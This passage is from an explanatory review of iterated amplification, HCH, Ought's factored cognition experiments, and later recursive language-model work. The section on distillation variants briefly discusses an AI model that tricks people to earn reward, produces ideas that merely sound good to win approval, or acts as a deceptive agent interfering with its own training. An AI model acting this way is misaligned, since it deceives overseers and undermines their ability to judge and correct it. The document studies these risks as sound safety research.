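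| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

Each question comes with a context, such as the full list of links in the network. X reads all of it, but neither H nor H′ does, and H can only look up one small fact at a time. This imitates a person having to ask about a hundred-page design document without reading it. Most of the computation goes into processing the context, so X did that once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

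The researchers started with contexts of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Ordinary supervised learning needed the same gradual increase to learn the tasks in a reasonable time.

Shortest path is the most interesting of the five because its subquestions aren't always smaller than the original question. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, it asks X for their distances to y and returns the closer one.

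In HCH, a person who passes on a question unchanged may end up accepting any answer. Here the program can improve on X's answer, because it checks the candidates against real links and sometimes brings in a new one. X's current answer is then a first guess for the next round to improve. This suggests that questions don't strictly have to get smaller, at least when facts from outside the loop keep coming in.

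### What the experiments found

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. With amplification, X came close to the same accuracy with only modestly more training steps, although it never saw a correct answer to any of the harder questions. The program that replaced H had to act between 6,000 and 24,000 times, hundreds or thousands of times less often than an expert would have had to supply labels.

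X still trained on a huge number of answers, but the system produced them itself, which took extra computation. The system called both X and H′ between three and ten times to produce each answer. X then trained on that answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it. Amplification therefore needed about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Training took no longer, because another machine could produce the answers in parallel.

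Christiano and colleagues expect iterated amplification to save human effort on realistic tasks too, since splitting a question can't be harder than answering it without help. But they expect those tasks to need far more than 24,000 examples of how to split a question. The programs in these experiments follow a few fixed rules, whereas predicting how a person would break down a real problem might require a high-quality language model.

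The main reason for caution is that the experiments used hand-written programs in place of people. These programs always split a question in a valid way and combine the answers correctly, and their primitive questions always get true answers. A person does none of this reliably. The paper states that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do.

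Three other simplifications matter. First, the tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check the results, which they couldn't do for tasks beyond human scale. Second, X learned only by copying answers. Third, the researchers knew in advance which subquestions would come up. This matters because X only becomes a good assistant for questions of the kind it has practised. If the training questions had all been about σ¹³, X would never have learned σ⁶, and H's first subquestion would have received a useless answer. For a city's transport plan, someone would first have to find out which subquestions people ask.

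The results show that a model can learn from its own amplified answers for a long time without training breaking down, provided the questions are split soundly. This was not obvious, because the training target keeps changing and is not tied to known correct answers. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this work was still the only implementation of IDA; experiments with language models came later.

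### Imitation, approval and reward

Copying answers is one way to do the distillation step. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* compares several, which differ in what X learns from the amplified system.

In imitative amplification, X trains to give the answer that the amplified system would give. This is the version whose limit is HCH, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time to reach. The approach is attractive because HCH consists only of people. Any fault in it must lie in how those people think and work together, and the designers can choose and instruct them. Hubinger thinks that imitation could train a model efficiently for mainly intellectual work, such as making decisions, but probably not for fine motor control.

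In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, however, Yudkowsky argues that it takes more ability to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. Christiano agreed, and said he did not rely on perfect imitation. A rough imitation can also be worse than none. If X can reproduce the first half of a long proof but not the second, it would do better to offer a simpler argument that it can finish.

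Approval-based amplification allows for this. X proposes an answer, the amplified system rates it, and X trains to get high ratings. Each rating applies only to that answer, so X has no direct incentive to plan ahead for future ratings. In a comment in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano calls this his preferred approach to distillation. He says the rating has to come from a person working with AI assistants because a person alone wouldn't understand what X was doing. He also argues that this approach needn't limit X's abilities, because X only has to become slightly weaker than its overseer and can defer to the overseer about long-term effects it can't judge itself.

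People often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. If trained on approval, X could therefore contribute ideas that no person in the tree would have thought of, and it might learn faster. But it could also learn to produce ideas that merely sound good. People will notice if such ideas soon fail in practice, but Hubinger warns that if the failure takes years to appear, the method may look better than it is until then.

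The ideal also changes, to a tree with a model at the top that seeks the approval of a person, who consults an earlier model, which sought the approval of another person with a still earlier model, and so on down. Showing that this tree is safe would require understanding every model in it as well as the people, which Hubinger considers quite difficult. He mentions that HCH can be recovered if the person first decides what they would have answered and then rates X's answer by how close it comes. But this gives up any idea that the person wouldn't have had, and getting such ideas was the main reason for using approval.

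Reinforcement learning can also be used in other ways. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications will involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and then training X to maximise it. One of Hubinger's variants combines imitation with a reward from an outside environment, such as a game. The person acts in the environment with X's help, and X gets a reward when the person does well. This teaches X to present information in a form that people can use, but it may equally teach X to change people's behaviour by tricking them.

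Designers can limit that risk by gradually reducing the weight of the reward until only imitation counts, in which case the ideal is HCH again. They can also keep the reward but limit how far X can deviate from HCH. Whether that is safe depends on how they measure the deviation and how much harm a small one can do.

In another variant, a separate agent learns to maximise the reward, and X learns to tell the person whatever they need to predict what that agent will do. The designers then discard the agent and use only X, aiming to gain the agent's skill without having to trust it afterwards. But a capable and deceptive agent could still interfere with what X learns during training or do damage directly, so the amplified system has to watch the agent as well as X.

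### The missing outside objective

A reward from an environment independently measures whether X's help was any good. Without that reward, the only measure is the judgement of a person who relies on X.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, explains what the outside signal does for AlphaGo Zero. Suppose its network mistakenly gives a bad position a high value. The search will then look for ways to reach that position, much like an agent with the wrong goal. But it will also evaluate the positions that follow, which turn out worse than the network predicted, and correct the value. Copying the search into the network brings back some errors, but fewer than the search removed. AlexMennen argues that IDA should aim for the same balance, in which distillation may damage alignment a little as long as the person repairs the damage in the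 next amplification step.

It is less clear whether a person can do this without an objective result like the outcome of a game. In a comment under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. But in those experiments, sound rules for splitting questions and true answers to the primitive questions provided much of the grounding that the result of the game provides in Go.

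Yudkowsky's objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* uses a different Go program. This one is a recurrent network, which repeatedly applies the same calculation to its own internal state, and its move gets somewhat better if it runs for longer. A naive follower of Christiano might train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let the program run for another 200 steps from there, and train on the result. Since the original network was trying to win at Go, the follower expects the new one to play even better.

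But suppose the original network stops improving at some point, however long it runs. The new networks may learn to reach that point faster, but there is no reason to expect them to get past it. The training never uses the result of a game, so it can't show whether the moves are getting better or worse. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified would become very intelligent by itself, given unlimited time.

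Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believes that people, even if each has only a short time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face." If so, people differ from the Go network in this respect, which is the only one that matters to the objection.

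His reply makes the safety of a training method depend on a claim about human thinking. The claim has some historical support, since people have corrected many of their own errors over the centuries. However, they could run experiments that exposed those errors, and they had whole careers to work in rather than a single afternoon.

Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But as he understood the proposal, each simulated person could work for only a day, because trainers could never collect enough examples if each one took a month. Like cousin_it, he doubted that a day was enough to master advanced mathematics. He suspected that such people could use it only by following a program that none of them understood. Christiano considered this a disagreement about whether thinking can be split up. He proposed finding simple, concrete tasks on which they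 expected different results, and then testing them.

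## Whether people can split hard problems into small parts

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people who each have only a short time can do hard thinking together. Ought spent 2018 and 2019 trying to find out, using people in place of the copies.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a tree like HCH in which each person has 15 minutes at a computer and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Three levels of copies would add more than 250,000 hours of work, more than anyone does in a lifetime. But each person would work for only 15 minutes, which isn't enough time to learn an unfamiliar field of physics.

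### What has to be true

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, give a loose version of the factored cognition hypothesis: people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into easier subtasks that are self-contained and interpretable. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. For example, someone working on part of a hard physics problem doesn't need to know that it has to do with physics. This is stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which the engineers who design the steering for an electric car know that they are working on a car.

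The hypothesis also claims both that a good way to split the problem exists and that people can find it. A mathematical proof, for example, splits into small steps that a reader can check one at a time, but this doesn't help anyone find the proof. In a debate between AI systems, the systems supply the steps and the person only has to check them, whereas the people in an HCH tree also have to find them.

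Christiano and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, because X can learn even if working together helps its copies only slightly. In the transit example, a final copy of X could answer the original question after reading the answers to the subquestions, and it only has to do better than a copy that hasn't read them. Christiano and colleagues also expect copies to be easier to coordinate than a human team. Developers train each copy only to solve the problem in front of it, so there are no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage. Human organisations have those problems and still often do much better than individuals.

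This is a modest requirement for one round of training, but it has to hold in every round, with a more capable X each time. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale. A steady gain of 10% per round, after any losses from distillation, would make the model about ten times better after 25 rounds. If the gain started at 10% and halved each round, the model would never get more than about 21% better. So the weaker claim is enough to start training, but how far training goes depends on whether splitting still helps with hard questions.

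### Thinking that is hard to divide

In a May 2018 talk, Ought named learning as a particularly challenging case. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved many easier ones and built up concepts and rules of thumb. If each person may spend at most 15 minutes on the task, the group has to replace this experience with something written down. Ought suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed representations of their meaning, so that later participants could check whether one statement implies another. It acknowledged that this resembles early symbolic AI, which tried to write down knowledge explicitly and failed. Ought hoped to do better because it could use methods that are far too laborious for people to carry out, since a trained model would eventually replace most of the work.

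Insight may be even harder to split into parts. People working on a difficult problem alternate between asking and answering questions, and each answer changes which question seems worth asking next. One critic of HCH models this by supposing that every answer increases a person's progress by a fraction c of what they have already achieved, so progress after n questions is proportional to (1 + c)ⁿ. Someone who works on a problem for decades can go through millions of small questions, so even a tiny c compounds into a large gain. A person in HCH with one hour gets much better answers from the copies they consult, but only has time to ask a few questions.

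The person could ask the copies which question to pursue. They would first ask what approach to take, then ask for the result of following it, which Ought's talk described as perhaps the most important kind of splitting. The critic replied that people usually find the right question only after working through worse ones, so choosing the approach may be about as hard as solving the problem. The formula is only a rough picture, and it might underestimate the value of a single answer from a very large tree. But it fits the ordinary experience of having plenty of time and being unable to think of a useful next question.

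Some knowledge only becomes useful when combined with other knowledge. An engineer who had worked in many design teams of about ten people recalled that members had to constantly explain things to each other until they understood much of each other's work. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away when someone realised that the team had misunderstood what the users wanted. Someone given only a self-contained question about the laser would probably have tried to fix the laser and missed the better algorithm.

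### Short turns at reading and programming

Ought's first experiments with groups used Mosaic, a web app that shows each participant one question at a time and hides the rest of the tree of questions. Ought held seven one-hour sessions over two months, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds at a time to answer the question in front of them or pass subquestions to others.

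A single person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer a question about an SAT passage, whereas the groups needed at least one to two hours. The groups therefore finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the really difficult part. Understanding an SAT passage takes careful reading but doesn't require learning a new concept.

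Some of the slowness came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought started to favour limits on how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters, over limits on time. It also introduced "oracles", participants who have all the background information and unlimited time. Oracles directly answer subquestions that others could clearly solve by splitting, and leave the doubtful ones for everyone else. This saves a lot of work, but an experiment with oracles tests the whole tree only if the other participants could really have solved the subquestions the oracles answered.

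Ought's other experiment that autumn was a relay. Each player worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a program. The next player took over the code and a shared document of notes. The relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the Project Euler website can confirm. In one of the simpler puzzles, players had to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

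Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers volunteered, started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. They estimate that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. They conclude that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, though they did not compare the two rigorously.

The success rate of one in ten looks worse than it is, because most of the relays ended before they had a fair chance. Each problem received about 70 minutes of work on average, roughly what one person would have needed without any handovers. There were few players for each problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns.

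The difficulties are clearer in the longest relay, in which 41 players worked on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers for a total of almost seven hours. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code contained a mistake that nobody found. Each player had ten minutes to understand the problem, understand a long program written by strangers, and find the mistake.

One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense without the rest of the problem. In a puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, someone had noted that the solution needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A later player could write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. The hypothesis requires subtasks like this, and players sometimes managed to create them.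 They also learned to label their notes so that others could skip sections, and spent some turns just tidying up.

It is hard to draw wider conclusions from the relay. In a comment under the published write-up, Goldhaber said that it wasn't particularly informative about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software might have caused the groups' difficulties. Ought also noted that some players couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions. The players also worked in sequence rather than splitting the problem into a tree of subtasks, and each could see the original problem, so the relay didn't test isolated subtasks.

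IDA depends on whether a chain of ten-minute players can solve problems that one ten-minute player can't, not on how efficiently the chain works. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer, which suggests that a chain can. However, another participant remembered that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Problems solved that way were within one fast programmer's reach, so they aren't evidence that a chain can do more than one player.

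### Splitting up the evaluation

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers piece by piece and instead had them choose between finished answers, splitting up the work of choosing. Ought calls this factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce that work in small steps. An evaluation can also serve as a reward, which measures how good a model's answer is even when the model can't imitate a demonstration exactly. Interesting tasks had also turned out to need extremely large trees.

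The new experiments gave a judge a question about a text, such as what the reviewer of a music album thinks of it. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly 100 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to make a wrong answer convincing. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing between them. Each question also received one honest and one malicious answer, and a different judge chose between those in the same way. Eventually, a judge had to choose without asking any questions. The experts could lie about everything except what the text said and where it said it, so judges could be sure only of quotations.

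Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this works reliably. The trees of questions again became too large. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels contain 258 questions. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on a tree with 42 subquestions for over two months without answering the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and the outcome of that branch settled the rest. This makes it possible to finish, but it relies on the experts picking the branch that contains their disagreement.

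Ought had also expected good ways of asking questions to emerge as participants tried to win. They came up with tactics, but many suited only the game's rules and this kind of review. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, proposed always asking the experts which procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then following it. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient by itself. It concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic should work on strategies full time, which suggests that people don't learn to split questions well just by playing.

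### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's last experiment in this series, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, was smaller and easier to measure. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was right or at least 90% sure that it was wrong. They then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert picked quotations from the review to rebut it.

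These arguments, which Ought calls claim trees, came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. No judge saw a whole depth-2 tree. Some estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true.

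The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 of them with true claims, and 2,722 judgements. A tree counted as convincing only if every step in it did, so one weak step was enough to reject the claim. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile and checking whether it was above a chosen threshold. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, while a low percentile makes the result depend on the most sceptical judges.

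Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake. For each depth, it looked for the rule with the highest recall among those with a precision above 0.8. The first three rows show the results, and the others show the depth-2 results under different rules.

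| Depth | Rule for accepting a step | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd percentile above 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th percentile above 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st percentile above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st percentile above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th percentile above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th percentile above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

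With the best rule at depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true (a precision of 0.91), and rejected 14 other true claims. It made 34 correct decisions out of 49, compared with 25 if it had rejected every claim. With about 32 estimates per tree, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so in practice almost any single judge could veto a claim by rating one step below 23%. Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, and most other rules did much worse, so the 0.91 is a best case for these trees and doesn't predict the precision on new ones.

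Some evidence depends less on the choice of rule. Judges who saw only the claims could not tell the true ones from the false, with a median estimate of 50% for both. When judges saw the arguments, they found clearly weak steps much more often in trees for false claims. At the 25th percentile, 9 of the 25 false trees had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true trees. So people who each saw one small part of an argument could sometimes tell that something was wrong with it.

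But they disagreed widely about nearly every step and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Ought then reviewed the mistakes made under the 25th-percentile rule with a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims had got through. In eight of these cases, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence, and in eight, individual steps were too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they looked convincing, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The rebutting expert could see the gap but could only reply with quotations, which couldn't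 show that evidence was missing.

In other cases, the evidence against a claim was spread over the whole review. Let S be a false claim, q a short quotation and t the full text. For many claims,

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

So the claim looked likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely in light of the rest of the review. One false claim described a film's activists as high-school students. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Scattered details, such as one character's college degree, made this clear to anyone who read the whole review, but they were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

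The same problem made judges reject true claims. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound original or moving without ever saying so, and no single sentence proves much. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 wrongly rejected claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8. Better quality control could probably prevent many of those mistakes. For indirect evidence, Ought proposed deeper trees, which could cover more of the text.

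The most important question here for HCH is whether deeper trees help, and the study couldn't answer it. It found no significant difference between depth 1 and depth 2, even though depth 2 had a small advantage in that some judges could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. Ought's staff had also chosen claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

*Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* reports that the organisation ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. A commenter on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a forum summary of the film-review study, asked whether this was really the last report, since the results didn't seem conclusive.

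### Companies as evidence

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the world had already run a much larger version of these experiments. He labelled his post a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He calls HCH the "Infinite Bureaucracy", and thinks that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive problems. HCH is usually defended on the grounds that everyone in it is trying to help, but Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. He mainly blames organisations' problems on the difficulty of coordinating specialists and defining what each should deliver to the others. He also worries that the most persuasive messages would win out as answers travel up the tree, whatever anyone intended.

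One objection is that groups achieve things that individuals can't. One commenter pointed out that nearly all start-ups sold for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth suspected that companies become valuable first and hire people afterwards, and mentioned that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Another commenter estimated from his own programming projects that output grows with about the square root of the team's size, so that 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. Even this inefficient scaling, if it held for copies of a model, would easily meet Christiano's requirement that working together should help at all.

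Wentworth agrees that 100 people get more done in a month than one person does. But he wants to know whether that holds when nobody does a large part of the work, and whether people can solve the alignment problem without meeting any subproblem that they can't split without missing something crucial. Successful companies are weak evidence for this, because their employees know what the company is trying to do, talk to each other every day and stay for years. People who each have 15 minutes can't do any of these things.

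Wei Dai questioned whether evidence from companies applies to HCH. Economic theories of why firms and markets waste resources assume that the participants have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and it is hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. HCH consists of copies of one person who want the same thing, and it has, in theory, an unlimited supply of free labour. Dai is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but asked why these two advantages wouldn't overcome the problems of real organisations.

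In reply, Wentworth pointed to start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. They had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone had the same goal. He thinks the main difficulty is information, because people who share a goal still have to find out which piece of work contributed what, and how much of a burden a request will be for someone else.

Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each person was allowed to do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiations, even though the housemates had trusted each other to be honest from the start. So it seems that people with compatible aims still need ways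 to tell each other how much their choices affect one another. Dai replied that gathering such information only takes labour, which HCH has in abundance. That seems right for work that the tree can split up, but it may not be able to split up the work of deciding what to ask and whom to tell.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, added that copies of a single model have an advantage in learning how to cooperate. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, while developers can work out a procedure for a model once and use it in every copy. Wentworth agreed, and said that if proposals rely on this advantage, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. Ought found that participants didn't discover good strategies by themselves, which fits this view because it suggests that the procedure needs far more work than a few evening sessions allow.

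Shah and Wentworth also agree on more than their argument suggests. Shah expects a group of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone, if they have time to get used to a procedure. Wentworth expects the same of a small team of his own copies, but he imagines them talking in person, posting on forums and offering rewards for solutions, and he thinks they would refuse to work in a tree at all.

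### Trees far larger than any experiment

Before anyone had played the relay, Shah predicted that it would take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone to solve a hard Project Euler problem, which came to about 1,500 players. He thought it would be hard to explain his progress in ten minutes even to a copy of himself, let alone to a stranger. For a 45-minute problem, he considered it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer alone. But he did not regard such results as strong evidence against iterated amplification.

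In his reply to Wentworth, Shah also discusses scale, mostly as a reason not to rely too heavily on intuitions that some problems, such as Ramanujan's, are out of HCH's reach. If each person may ask two subquestions and every round of training adds one level to the tree, 100 rounds approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or roughly 10³⁰, assuming that distillation loses nothing. Shah guesses that real losses might multiply the number of rounds by 100, which he still considers feasible. A tree of that size could think differently from a person. For example, it could try enormous numbers of approaches and keep those that work, so no one would need to have the right idea early on.

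Wentworth objected that bureaucracies get worse as they grow. This might reverse at some enormous size, but people could defend any failed idea by saying it will work at a scale nobody has tried. Shah partly agreed, conceding that the size of the tree is a reason for optimism only if a large group does at least slightly better than a medium one, and a medium group slightly better than a single person. His confidence that larger groups do better rests on the tree's other differences from companies, such as less politics and a shared procedure, and on a higher opinion of small real-world teams than Wentworth's.

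Experiments with people can test this condition, at least for the first few levels, by giving trees of different depths the same questions and the same limits on reading and time. Ought's film-review study came closest to this. It found that seeing some evidence was better than seeing none, but it did not find that a second level improved on the first. Since each tree had only about four steps and the judges disagreed so much, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

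A tougher test would be to have people who don't know a subject solve the hardest exercise in its textbook, with each person working for at most 30 minutes. The critic who modelled progress as (1 + c)ⁿ was 85% confident that Ought would not achieve anything equivalent. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage it either without additional tricks, and accepted that iterated amplification might work even if no group of people could ever demonstrate this. In his view, Ought chose tasks where success would help make the case for safety, and never meant failure to rule out factored cognition. Success on the textbook exercise would therefore be strong evidence for HCH, but failure would barely change either side's view. Larger trees need more labour than volunteers can provide, and Ought had discussed early on meeting that need by reusing recorded answers and training models to do some of the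 splitting.

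## Splitting and distilling work with language models

Language models can do the work that large trees require. In the first large test, a team at OpenAI managed by Christiano and Leike trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe their method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They also consider it a form of recursive reward modelling, because summaries of the parts help people judge a summary of the whole.

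### Summarising a book from its parts

The training books had over 100,000 words on average, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A short program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the entire book, usually after three rounds of joining. Because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, the model also read its own summaries of what came before.

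People supervised single steps in this tree. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two model summaries, and a reward model trained on these choices was used to train GPT-3 further. Each step counted as a separate task, so a good summary of the book earned no reward for the passage summaries below it. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Higher up the tree, that text was made up of the model's earlier summaries, and people didn't check against the book itself.

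This saved a lot of time, because reading a book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as a single step. In the time people spent producing 100,000 judgements and sample summaries of single steps, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books. In a separate test on single passages, comparisons took about a third as long to collect as written summaries. Once the model had learned from 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, it also learned more from comparisons than from further written summaries. These results give some support to Christiano's preference for distilling by approval rather than by imitation.

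The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than any of the single steps, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

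Training on the upper levels didn't help with this, though it should have. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that joined them did about as well as one trained on the full tree. The last model trained on the full tree did worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't determine why. They noticed that people agreed less often about which summary was better when the summaries underneath were less coherent, so the training signal was weakest near the top, where iterated amplification depends on it most.

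Some information was also lost between the parts. The model was given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may turn out to matter only at the end, and in other stories love or resentment may build up through hints that are each too small for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same trouble with film reviews, whose meaning was often spread over the whole text.

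Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of splitting might solve some of these problems, but probably not all. They would also have liked people to judge each summary against the book, using the lower summaries as an aid, but GPT-3 could not take in enough text for this. For the same reason, they left out distillation, in which a single model would learn to summarise a book directly. The experiment therefore tested whether people can supervise a tree of small tasks, but not whether a single model can learn to do the work of the whole tree.

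### Answering subquestions in isolation

Splitting a question might also make a model's reasoning easier to check. Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. But this text can leave out what decided the answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, which the model can split into two questions about dates. In one version, the model asked and answered the subquestions in a single text. In the other, it answered them in separate calls that left out the original question, then combined the answers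 in a final call, much as in HCH.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering in separate calls made the model rely more on its stated reasoning and less on the user's hint, probably because most of the calls didn't include the hint. The final call did include it, which may explain the remaining loss. Another test, in which the correct choice in every sample question was "A", showed no clear difference between the methods.

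Answering subquestions separately was less accurate than using a chain of thought. With sample questions but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right, and answering subquestions separately improved on that score by only a third as much as a chain of thought did. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again unchanged. Ought's relay players had the same difficulty and rarely managed to leave a task that a stranger could do.

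If planting a mistake in a model's reasoning changes its answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, so the reasoning is worth inspecting. But a genuine mistake will change the answer just as easily, which means faithful reasoning helps only if someone checks it.

### Models that call themselves

In the book experiment, people had decided how to split the text. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of later methods, compares such fixed plans with plans that a model makes for each question. A fixed plan is predictable but can't adapt to the question. A model can adapt its plan, but it may skip a necessary step or add irrelevant ones.

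Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose how to split its input. They store the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model at first sees only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and call a language model on any piece. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, whose results are stored in further variables. This is close to strong HCH, where a person can pass on a pointer to a book without reading it.

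*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design as a stack of frames, each holding the text of one subproblem. As in weak HCH, the model reads only the top frame and, when it finishes, returns only the answer to the calling frame.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of tree depth, which Ought's film-review study had been too small to settle. At depth 0, the model could write code but not call other models. At depth 1, it could call an ordinary model, and at depths 2 and 3, the models it called could make calls of their own. The table shows scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini, and for the open model Qwen3-Coder.

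| Task | Model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare nearly all pairs of entries in a list | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
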